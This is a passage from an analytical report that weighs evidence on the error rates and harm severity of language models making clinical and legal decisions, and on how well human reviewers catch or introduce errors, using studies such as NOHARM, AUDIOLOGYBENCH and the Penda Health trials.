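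Researchers also have to decide how specific an answer must be. If the record gives "infected kidney stone" and the model answers "urinary infection", one grader might accept the answer and another reject it. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) tested a diagnostic method on several sets of cases. With the language model DeepSeek, the method averaged 55.2% accuracy overall but only 21.3% on ER-Reason, a set of emergency cases. Some models did better on ER-Reason when shown a few sample diagnoses, apparently because the samples revealed how detailed the answer should be. Some of the answers marked wrong may therefore have shown a correct understanding of the patient's condition but not given the expected level of detail.

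The error rate also depends on what is counted. A physician checked 468 prescriptions that MIRA had written for 56 patients and found the wrong numeric dose in 11 of them. That is 2.4% of prescriptions, but almost 20% of patients if each wrong dose went to a different patient. The rate per patient is more useful here because a single wrong dose can hurt someone.

### Why two systems with a 2% error rate can differ in harm

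Suppose two systems each decide 10,000 prescription renewals and each gets 200 wrong. A mild error might be a 30-day supply where 90 days would have been fine, so the patient makes an extra trip to the pharmacy. A moderate error might be a renewal without an overdue kidney test, and a severe one might be lisinopril for a pregnant woman. *First, do NOHARM*, which measures the potential harm in models' medical advice, gives these three levels of severity weights of 1, 8 and 24. Total harm is then:

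*H* = *n*(mild) + 8*n*(moderate) + 24*n*(severe)

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe | All errors | Error rate | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 190 | 8 | 2 | 200 | 2% | 302 |
| System B | 100 | 60 | 40 | 200 | 2% | 1,540 |

System B does about five times as much harm with the same error rate. A system that made only mild errors, but made them on 10% of renewals, would score 1,000 and also be safer than System B.

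The result depends on the weights, and nobody has measured the right ones. NOHARM uses 1, 8 and 24 because small changes to those weights barely altered the ranking of models. That is a sensible way to choose weights for a ranking, but it doesn't establish how many extra pharmacy trips are as bad as one injured fetus. If the answer were 200, System B would do about thirteen times as much harm as System A. Anyone who uses a weighted score to justify full automation should check whether the score would still justify it with a much heavier weight on severe errors.

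In a separate experiment with 80 constructed cases of pneumonia and lung clots, MIRA admitted to hospital all 38 patients who needed admission and 9 of the 42 who could have gone home, an error rate of about 11%. All nine errors were on the safer side. Sending home nine patients who needed a bed would have produced the same error rate but a much worse result. It is encouraging that MIRA missed no necessary admissions, but 38 patients are too few to show that such misses are rare.

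### Errors of omission and errors of commission

Errors of omission accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors in NOHARM. An error of omission is a failure to do something necessary, such as ordering an urgent test. Arguments about AI safety in medicine tend to focus on errors of commission, which are harmful actions such as prescribing a drug that the patient cannot safely take.

NOHARM uses 100 cases based on electronic messages in which primary care physicians at Stanford asked specialists for advice. For each case, the researchers listed the actions a physician might plausibly take, and three physicians rated each of the 4,249 actions from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action that all three rated 9 is a severe omission, and recommending one that all three rated 1 is a severe commission. Another language model then compared each system's written advice with the list. It agreed with physicians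 about as closely as they agreed with each other.

In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted severely to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, considered it reasonable to try again cautiously, giving other drugs first and infusing nivolumab more slowly. A person reading Gemini's plan could see the risky step, but when a plan leaves out an essential test, the reader has nothing to notice, and under full automation nobody else is responsible for ordering the test.

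The share of cases with the potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across the main systems in the study. Tools that search medical references before answering had the lowest rates. Doing nothing, which the researchers scored for comparison, could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. By this measure, even one of the weaker systems could be better for a patient than no advice, though it might not be better than seeing a good specialist.

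Rates near 25% probably overstate the danger. The automated grader often counted an action as missing when the advice implied it without stating it. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up. If a model recommends an antibiotic but does not tell the patient to return if the fever persists, a physician using the plan would often add that instruction. A fully automated service would have to include it, so the strict standard suits full automation better than advice to a physician.

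*IatroBench* (2026) also found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick all had higher average harm scores for omissions than for commissions. GPT-5.2 had the lowest commission score of the five, 0.09 compared with DeepSeek's 0.48, but its omission score was higher than DeepSeek's, 1.13 compared with 0.85. A safety test that counts only dangerous recommendations could therefore favour the wrong model, because it would miss what the model leaves out. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of African primary care, evaluators did find potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8% of responses, and they considered 2.5% of responses a major safety concern.

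In NOHARM, 101 generalist physicians wrote plans for the same cases as the models, and their work was scored with the same checklist and grader. Even the physicians who used GPT-5.4 scored below the leading models alone. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* found that clinicians in Kenya also received worse ratings than models for potential harm. Some of the gap in NOHARM may come from physicians leaving routine advice unwritten, although the instructions asked them for a complete plan. This does not explain the whole gap, because physicians also left out many appropriate actions that they saw the models suggest in the chat.

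### High average quality with a few dangerous records

A model's average results can look excellent even when it gets a few cases badly wrong. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 256 patients with acute poisoning at a Chinese hospital. The hospital requires a record of the diagnosis, treatment plan and likely outcome after a senior physician's first ward round. In November 2025, the researchers had two models write this record from the earlier notes. Three senior emergency physicians then graded the models' records and the originals without knowing who had written them.

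| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | GPT-5.1 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality, out of 25 | 24.14 | 23.30 | 23.86 |
| Errors per record | 2.56 | 2.31 | 1.38 |
| Omissions per record | 1.62 | 1.45 | 0.68 |
| Fabrications per record | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| High-harm records | 8 (3.1%) | 5 (2.0%) | 2 (0.8%) |

DeepSeek had the best average quality but also the most high-harm records, which are records with an error that could cause permanent harm or worse. A hospital choosing by average quality would therefore have picked the model with the most high-harm records. DeepSeek attributed a scratch on the arm of a patient with depression to a skin condition that the notes did not mention. GPT-5.1 ordered too low a level of nursing care for a critically ill patient.

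The physicians also made serious mistakes, including confusing milligrams with grams and recording blood-pressure drugs that nobody had given. They fabricated information about as often as the models did. The models' clearest weakness was again omissions, which they made more than twice as often per record as the physicians did.

The evidence on high-harm records is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.02 suggests. That value means that a difference this large between the three groups would arise by chance only 2% of the time if the true rates were equal. But an ordinary chi-square test on 8, 5 and 2 high-harm records out of 256 in each group gives a p-value of about 0.16. A test that paired the records for each patient might give a different answer. Zhu and colleagues also report no significant difference in average harm on a scale from 0 to 7, but the published averages of 0.82, 0.71 and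 0.45 differ by far more than chance would readily explain. The study is therefore good evidence that the models made more errors, and somewhat more harmful ones on average, but it doesn't reliably show how much more often they make the most harmful errors.

The physicians also had an advantage in the comparison, because the senior physician had seen the patient and the models had only the notes. Some of the models' errors may therefore come from missing information rather than poor reasoning. The comparison is still fair for a decision about full automation, since the software would not see the patient either.

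### Wrong readings with safe recommendations

A model can misread a test result and still give safe advice. In August 2025, Li, Mo and colleagues gave 67 hearing cases to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 Thinking (*Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)*, 2026). Each case had a written history and images of test results, including audiograms, which chart the quietest sounds a person can hear at each pitch. The models had to report the test results, give a diagnosis and recommend what to do.

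When reporting the results, the models made critical errors in 95 of 268 answers (35.4%), including invented findings and the wrong severity of hearing loss. An error of only 5 to 10 decibels can change how an audiologist classifies a patient. However, 98.1% of the recommendations passed, and the grader found none of them dangerous.

This is likely because the same advice suits many different results. A referral to an ear specialist or a hearing-aid assessment can be sensible whether the loss is 45 decibels or 60. This is reassuring if an audiologist repeats the measurements at the appointment. If other software uses the model's numbers to program a hearing aid, the 35.4% matters much more than the safe recommendations.

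Switching to another of the four models would hardly have improved the scores. The choice of model accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in scores, while the type of question accounted for about a third. All four models dated from 2025, though, and newer ones may read charts better.

The grader was itself a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, and it was poor at judging individual reports of results. Two audiologists regraded 80 of the reports while looking at the images and found critical errors in 26. The grader had flagged 19 of those, but 34 of its 53 flags were wrong. After adjusting for how the 80 reports were chosen, Li and colleagues estimated a critical-error rate of 36.2% from the grader's judgements and 28–34% from the audiologists'. The estimates were close because the grader's false alarms and missed errors largely cancelled out. An automated grader like this could help estimate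 an overall error rate but be nearly useless for deciding which patients need a second look.

### Why exam scores overstate performance on real files

A medical exam question usually contains the relevant facts, leaves out most of the irrelevant ones and offers a short list of answers, one of which is right. In practice, someone has to decide which facts to look for. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, adds that real decisions involve incomplete or conflicting evidence and changing circumstances. A model can therefore pass the exam and still fail to order the diagnostic test that would settle a real case.

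Models may also have seen some exam questions, or very similar ones, during training. This could explain why models in the audiology study scored above 95% on multiple-choice questions of the kind found on websites but did worse on questions from textbooks. On short questions about published research, which had no answer options, the best model got only 30% right.

The classic demonstration of the gap used models that are now several generations old. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) used MIMIC-IV records from 2,400 real patients with abdominal pain, each of whom had appendicitis, pancreatitis, or an inflamed gallbladder or bowel. The researchers could not send the records to commercial services under the data rules, so they tested Llama 2, Meta's openly available model, and models derived from it. Some of these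 matched or beat ChatGPT on medical exams.

Three of the models went through the full process. Given all the information, they diagnosed 58.8% to 67.8% of patients correctly, but only 45.5% to 54.9% when they had to request the examinations and tests themselves. Four hospital physicians, who received all the information for 80 of the patients, averaged 87.5% to 92.5% depending on their country and seniority. The models also failed at tasks that need no medical training, such as saying whether a laboratory value was above or below the normal range printed beside it. Asking one model for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" cut its accuracy on gallbladder inflammation by 10.6 percentage points.

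Hager and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were not ready to make clinical decisions on their own. That was right about Llama 2, but their numbers are not good evidence about current models. Hager and three of those colleagues have since helped build a larger test from the same database, with 10,000 cases and 19 possible diagnoses (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026, *MIMIC-Note-Extract*). On this test, Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller and faster models, diagnosed 88.7% of cases correctly with full information and 87.9% when it had to gather the information itself.

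| | All information supplied | Model requests information | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, four conditions | 58.8% | 45.5% | 13.3 points |
| OASST, four conditions | 67.8% | 54.9% | 12.9 points |
| WizardLM, four conditions | 65.1% | 53.9% | 11.2 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 19 conditions | 88.7% | 87.9% | 0.8 points |

The tests are not identical, but the newer one has many more conditions to tell apart, so an easier task is unlikely to explain the improvement. Having to ask for information used to make these systems get more than a tenth of their cases wrong, but in the newer test it made almost no difference. The old objection that models can answer exam questions but can't work through a patient's file is now much weaker.

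The format of the question still matters with newer models. In *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly diagnosed about 96% of patients who each had one of Hager's four conditions, but the instructions named the four and asked the model to choose among them. Random guessing would average 25% on such a test, and a patient in a real emergency department might have none of the four.

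The histories in MIRA's test were also tidier than those real patients give, because they came from discharge summaries, which hospital staff write at the end of a stay, when they usually know what was wrong. A patient who mumbles, forgets a drug or changes the story is harder to question. The files also contained results only for tests that someone had chosen to order, and a clinician had already performed the physical examination. A different study in *Nature* compared AMIE, a conversational medical system, with 21 primary care physicians in 100 simulated cases that each ran over several visits. Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* reported that AMIE did as well as the physicians or better. The study extends the evidence beyond a single decision, but not to real patients.

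### Legal research

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put more than 200 legal questions to research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell to lawyers. These tools search legal databases before they answer, but between 17% and 33% of their answers contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. GPT-4 without such a search made these errors in 43% of its answers. The results show that connecting a model to good documents reduces errors without eliminating them, much as retrieval does with medical guidelines. The researchers ran the tests in 2024, so the rates describe older products, and they did not measure how often lawyers make the same mistakes.

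In June 2025 the High Court of England and Wales criticised a filing against Qatar National Bank in which 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The claimant had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. Rulings like this can't provide an error rate, because they include only the errors that somebody caught, and nobody counts the filings without errors.

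They probably also overrepresent the errors that are easiest to find. An opposing lawyer needs only one search of a legal database to discover that a case does not exist. But someone has to read the judgment to discover that a real case does not support the argument, so a false description of a real case is more likely to go unnoticed and affect the result.

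## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Human reviewers correct some of a model's errors and introduce others. In one medical study, physicians stopped about 34% of the model's wrong answers, and in another, clinicians stopped at most 42% of the model's harmful recommendations. Whether human review is worth keeping depends mostly on how often the model is wrong and how many sound decisions the reviewer wrongly overturns.

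### When review makes things worse

As in the earlier example of 100 renewals, the error rate after review is the share of cases in which the reviewer misses an error plus the share in which she spoils a right decision:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

If the reviewer replaces one wrong answer with another, that error counts as missed. Here are two hypothetical services that each decide 10,000 cases.

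| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Model error rate, *e* | 5% | 1% |
| Catch rate, *c* | 40% | 30% |
| False override rate, *f* | 1% | 1% |
| Errors before review | 500 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 200 | 30 |
| Errors the reviewer adds | 95 | 99 |
| Errors after review | 395 (3.95%) | 169 (1.69%) |

Review helps service A and hurts service B, although the two reviewers are fairly similar. This is because service B's reviewer has only 100 errors to correct and could wrongly change any of 9,900 sound decisions.

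The reviewer corrects as many errors as she adds when the model's error rate, *e*, equals *f*/(*c* + *f*), which is about 2.4% for service A and 3.2% for service B. Below that rate, she adds more than she corrects, so a better model can make her review harmful even if she works exactly as before. For review to reduce errors in service B, she would have to change fewer than about one in 330 of the model's right decisions to wrong ones.

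A physician's catch rate may also fall. After approving 300 sound renewals, she has little reason to expect the next one to be dangerous, so she may well read it less carefully.

Weighting errors by severity can reverse both results. NOHARM's weights are 1 for mild errors, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. If the 30 errors that service B's reviewer corrects are moderate and the 99 she adds are mild, she removes 240 points of harm and adds 99, so review reduces harm. If the 200 errors that service A's reviewer corrects are mild, and she adds 90 mild errors and five severe ones, she removes 200 points and adds 210, so review increases harm. In general, review reduces harm when *ecs*₁ is larger than (1 − *e*)*fs*₂, where *s*₁ is the average severity of the errors the reviewer corrects and *s*₂ that of the errors she adds.

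A reviewer who wrongly rejects the model's advice does little harm if this only delays the renewal of a blood-pressure prescription, but in an emergency the same mistake could kill the patient.

### Beating the physician and beating the model

Most studies of people working with AI measure whether a person does better with the AI than without it, which is what a hospital needs to know when deciding whether to give its physicians a model. To decide whether to remove the physicians, the hospital needs to know whether the physician and the model together do better than the model alone, which is a much harder test to pass.

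*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared people working with AI to each working alone, using 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people without it by 0.64 standard deviations, which would put the average assisted person ahead of about three-quarters of the unassisted ones. But the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

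The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same interface for different tasks. People were worse than the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews, and the combination also did worse than the AI. In identifying birds, people were better than the AI, and the combination outperformed both. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong.

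Most of these experiments are too old to tell us much about current language models, and many of the participants were crowdworkers or students. But clinical studies have found similar results. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that medical AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that a clinician working with AI rarely does better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked specifically at language models and found that, in studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not always outperform it.

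*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) disputes the pessimistic reading. It re-analysed all 74 papers behind the 106 experiments and argues that the experiments paid too little attention to human learning. The objection is fair, because people can't learn when to distrust a system if nobody tells them when it was wrong. But it is less reassuring for prescription renewals, where a physician who approves a bad renewal may never hear about it and so could be working under conditions similar to those in the experiments.

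*AI Consilium* recounts an early randomized trial, published by Goh and colleagues in 2024, in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a later trial by the same group, 92 physicians worked through five written cases. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (Fraser, 2026) reports that physicians with GPT-4 scored 43%, those without it scored 37%, and the model alone scored about the same as the physicians who used it.

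One explanation for the 2024 result was that physicians had little practice with such a tool. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, therefore built a version of GPT-4 that listed where its diagnosis agreed and disagreed with the physician's and criticised both diagnoses. They tested it with 70 US physicians on up to six difficult cases each. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they consulted the model after making their own diagnosis and 85% when they consulted it first. The model alone scored 87% according to the paper's results section, but 90% according to its abstract.

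The better design clearly helped the physicians, but the trial did not show that they improved on the model, which scored highest on its own. The difference between the model and the physicians who used it was not statistically significant. However, the researchers graded only 30 of the model's answers, so the trial could easily have missed a modest difference in either direction.

In the dermatology study *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 exam-style questions. They first answered alone, then could change their answers after seeing one with citations from CORA, a language-model system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

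That is a success by the first test. The published counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have done better to accept all its answers.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews, in Vaccaro and colleagues | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird photographs, in Vaccaro and colleagues | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Difficult diagnoses, Everett and colleagues | 75% | 87% | 82–85% |
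| Dermatology questions, Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |

The dermatologists finished with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, a catch rate of 34%. They finished with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right, a false override rate of 10%. At those rates, review would reduce errors only if the model were wrong more than about 24% of the time. The dermatologists had advice while answering questions, rather than a finished decision to approve, so reviewers in a real service might override less often and might also catch fewer errors.

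Some combinations of human and model outperform either one alone. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a study of end-of-life care, healthcare professionals rated texts for medical validity. An estimated 85.4% of ratings were 4 or higher when a physician had revised the model's draft, compared with 64.6% for physicians alone and 53.3% for the model alone. This fits a pattern in the older experiments, where combinations did better at creating content than at choosing between options. Someone editing a letter can improve one sentence and keep the rest, while someone reviewing a renewal mostly has to accept or reject it.

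Pooling separate judgements can also work. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which groups of several people and several AI systems gave the most reliable diagnoses, because the people and systems made different errors. However, the researchers used written cases rather than real patients, and few services could afford to have several physicians judge every renewal.

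### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Automation bias is the best-known reason why reviewers miss errors. CORA's citations made it worse, or were at least associated with it. In 48 decisions, a physician started with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from CORA. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they judged that none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one citation seemed to support it.

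This complicates the idea that citations make a model's answers easy to check. Citations usually help, since CORA was right much more often when its citations supported its answer. But a reviewer who relies on this will be least suspicious of a wrong answer with a plausible source. The numbers are small, though, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random. Physicians who were already unsure of their answers may have been more likely both to see the citations as supportive and to change their minds.

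In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then to repeat the task at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. The AI improved performance overall, but in about 7% of cases, an expert dropped a correct estimate and followed the AI to a wrong one. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied less on the AI.

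A low rate such as 7% can be falsely reassuring if it is a share of all decisions, including those where the error could not have happened. CORA's wrong answers led physicians to abandon a right answer 17 times. That is 2.3% of all 736 decisions, but 35% of the 48 in which the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The 35% is the relevant figure for a reviewer whose job is to stop the model's errors.

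Explaining the AI's reasoning does not reliably fix this. *AI Consilium* describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which deliberately biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels significantly affected how well humans and AI performed together.

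Reviewers also reject good advice, which gets much less attention. In 61 of the dermatologists' 67 false overrides, the physician had started with a wrong answer and did not adopt CORA's right one. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, which summarises a talk by the radiology researcher Pranav Rajpurkar, describes the same problem on a larger scale in a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was better than 78% of the radiologists on a standard measure of accuracy, yet giving them its output did not improve their accuracy on average. The summary attributes this to "automation neglect", meaning that the radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight.

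Warning reviewers about automation bias could therefore make final decisions less accurate. A warning may raise the catch rate, but if it makes reviewers suspicious of everything, the false override rate rises too. An accurate model makes far more right decisions than wrong ones, so even a small rise in the false override rate can outweigh a larger rise in the catch rate.

### Two studies in Kenyan clinics

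*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies and found that most measured performance on a task over a short period and few measured what happened to patients. Two studies at Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, come closer to ordinary clinical work. Most of the clinicians there are clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe independently.

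The earlier of the two, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters. Between July and September 2024, clinicians could press a button in the record system to get advice from GPT-4o. They appeared to adopt 25 of the 115 potentially harmful recommendations fully and 42 partly, so 67 reached the final record. They did not act on the other 48 (42%).

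Even 42% may overstate the catch rate. In 62% of encounters, the advice led to no change in the notes, so some of the 48 clinicians may have ignored the harmful recommendation because they ignored most recommendations, without noticing anything wrong with it. On the other hand, clinicians who partly adopted a recommendation could have taken only the safe part, and follow-up reviews found no patient harmed by the advice. The tool also reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes in 118 encounters, more than the 67 in which harmful advice reached the record.

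Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomized trial at the same clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a newer version of the tool, which gave advice automatically as the officers wrote their notes. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

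Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the model and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw failure rate was higher with the model while the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, accounted for 23% of the patients in the model group and 9% of the others.

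The trial is stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. Clinicians with the model wrote better notes and more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan, so it is a little surprising that their patients did not clearly do better. Many patients may have had illnesses that would have improved anyway. The trial found no sign of added harm, with 14 deaths or hospital admissions in the model group and 17 in the other. But Agweyu and colleagues say it was too small to detect rare harms, and cite an estimate that measuring modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

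Clinicians in the trial also rejected good advice. The tool raised a red alert when it classified something in the clinician's notes as wrong or harmful. An expert panel examined 1,000 of these alerts and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their response unjustified in 716 cases.

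Unlike the panel, the clinicians had seen the patients, so there may have been good reasons for some of those decisions, but probably not for most. No group in the trial received care from the model alone, so we cannot tell from the result whether patients would have done better without the clinicians, and someone still had to examine the patients.

### Why correct overrides do not reveal the catch rate

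Hospitals that already use AI often have records of every time a clinician overrode it. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* lists overrides and edits among the evidence that human review produces. Even if experts found that most overrides were right, that would not show that review works, because these records leave out the AI errors that clinicians accepted.

Suppose radiologists review an AI system's readings of 10,000 scans and override 200 of them. Experts find that 180 of the overrides were right, so the radiologists' corrections are usually right and 180 patients are better off. But the catch rate is 180 divided by all the errors the AI made, and it can't be calculated from the override records because they omit the errors nobody noticed.

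| Errors the AI made | Errors corrected | Errors missed | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| 400 | 180 | 220 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 180 | 820 | 18% |

All three rows are consistent with the same 200 overrides, so the records can't show how many dangerous errors still get through. They do give an estimate of the false overrides, which is 20 here. If all errors are equally serious, review therefore did more good than harm in this example.

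To find out, the hospital has to check scans that the radiologists accepted. If independent experts re-read a random 500 of the 9,800 accepted scans and find 10 errors, all 9,800 probably contain about 196. The catch rate is then roughly 180 out of 376, or 48%. The experts should not see the AI's reading first, or they may miss the same errors.

Hospitals can also run the AI silently, recording its decisions without showing them to anyone, and compare those decisions with what happened to the patients. This measures the model's error rate without any influence from reviewers. It doesn't measure the catch rate, because nobody is reviewing the decisions.

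### What a reviewer needs

*Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al.), a Viewpoint in *The Lancet* from June 2026, argues that human oversight of medical AI works more as symbolic reassurance than as real protection because of time pressure, automation bias and the institutions in which clinicians work. The measured catch rates suggest that this is too strong as a general claim. Stopping a third of a model's errors is poor but real protection, and the physicians in the sepsis experiment greatly improved on the AI's advice in complex cases.

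It is harder to answer their argument that a reviewer, who sees one patient at a time, can't see that a system treats one group of patients worse than another. If the renewal software escalated 12% of requests from Spanish speakers and 6% of the rest, each decision might look reasonable by itself. Adding more reviewers, or better ones, would not expose the pattern. Someone would have to compare the rates for the two groups.

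Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* presents a commentary written with researchers at Erasmus MC, a Dutch hospital. It names four conditions for effective oversight: reviewers must know the system, have time to assess its outputs, have authority to challenge them, and be able to intervene in practice. These conditions are sensible and easy to check for a particular job.

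Review time is the easiest factor to check. Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent ten to twelve minutes on each case. At ten minutes each, forty refill requests would take almost seven hours. Refills are simpler than difficult diagnoses, but a service that allows its reviewers 30 seconds per request is not getting the kind of review these trials measured.

Reviewers should know where the system tends to fail. Knowing that a model often leaves out questions about pregnancy helps a physician decide which renewals to look at closely, while knowing that it is 95% accurate doesn't. She also needs a way to find facts the model lacked, such as access to the full medical record or the patient's phone number.

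Reviewers can have the authority to overrule a model and still find it hard to use. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes an endocrinologist who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan that an AI tool has flagged as probable cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she rejects it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may turn out to be wrong. This makes accepting the flag the easier choice, whatever the law says about her responsibility. An organisation could reduce the imbalance by asking reviewers for a short reason when they accept a high-risk decision as well as when they reject one.

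The ability to intervene depends largely on timing, and retrospective review usually comes too late to prevent the first dose.

### Whether to judge before seeing the model's answer

There is only weak evidence that reviewers make better decisions when they decide each case before seeing the model's answer, a common proposal for keeping it from influencing them. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, which summarises the same 52 clinical studies, reports that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one followed the other. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the model's answer first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps, though overall scores did not differ significantly. All of the dermatologists answered before they saw CORA's answer, but they still abandoned some right answers.

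There are still good reasons for the physician to record her judgement of some cases before she sees the model's answer. The record shows what she would have decided alone, which an organisation needs to know to measure whether she adds anything. Judging first also makes her errors less likely to match the model's. But she has to do the whole job herself, which removes most of the savings from using a model. Doing this for a random sample of cases would provide the measurement with much less work.

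If a model is meant to analyse a case independently of a physician, software should withhold the physician's answers until the model has finished. Everett and colleagues gave their model each case and the physician's answers in the same text, and instructed it to analyse the case before considering the answers. The transcripts suggested that the answers influenced its analysis anyway, which withholding them would have prevented.

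### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

An organisation can measure the catch rate directly by inserting cases with known mistakes into the reviewer's queue and counting how many she stops. One such case might be a renewal of lisinopril for a patient whose file mentions a positive pregnancy test. The software must keep any planted case she approves from reaching a pharmacy. Fifty planted cases give only a rough estimate. If she catches 30, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%.

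The planted errors also have to resemble the ones the model makes. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains why in a paper about programs that write and test software. Let *b*(*x*) be the probability that the model makes an error in case *x*, and *t*(*x*) the probability that the reviewer misses it. If the two are independent within each case, the share of all cases in which an error gets through is:

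*P* = E[*b*] E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

E is the average over all cases. The last term, the covariance, is positive when the cases that are hard for the model are also hard for the reviewer.

Suppose a service handles 900 plain cases and 100 difficult ones. The model makes errors in 1% of the plain cases and 30% of the difficult ones, and the reviewer misses 20% of errors in plain cases and 80% in difficult ones. If the organisation tests her by planting errors in random cases, she will miss about 26% of them, which suggests a catch rate of 74%. But the model makes 9 errors in plain cases and 30 in difficult ones, and she misses about 26 of those 39, so her catch rate for real errors is only 34%.

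Ghanem proposes dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the model's own errors by her miss rate on independently planted errors. A ratio of 1 would mean that her misses are unrelated to the model's errors. Here the ratio is about 2.5. An organisation with such a ratio would do better to find a reviewer with different knowledge, or a simple program that checks for known drug interactions, than to ask the same physician to read more carefully.

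### Loss of skill

Reviewers can also come to catch fewer errors over the years if the model does the work that used to keep them in practice. Fraser warns of this and cites a 2025 colonoscopy study in which the detection rate for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous, fell by 6% when AI assistance was introduced.

A fall like this is evidence of lost skill only if it appears in procedures physicians do without the AI. In procedures with the AI, it would suggest a problem with the tool or with how physicians used it. Even for procedures without the AI, a before-and-after comparison can't separate lost skill from other changes, such as a heavier workload or patients who were less likely to have adenomas. Finding a growth on a moving video is quite different from noticing a missing question in a file, so the size of the effect may not carry over to prescriptions.

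The concern is still reasonable, because a physician who only approves renewals gets less practice at deciding them. Lost practice would matter most during an outage or after a faulty update, when she would have to work without the model. Reviewers could get regular practice by deciding a sample of cases without seeing the model's answer, and the results would show whether their accuracy was falling.

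## Sending only some cases to a person

A reviewer who checks every case spends most of her time on decisions the model got right. Selective review sends her only the cases where the model is most likely to be wrong and automates the rest. This can remove a large share of the errors with much less work, provided there is a reliable way to identify the doubtful cases. A language model's own confidence is only a moderately good guide to which cases those are, and the reviewer never sees the errors the model makes with full confidence.

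### How a threshold divides the cases

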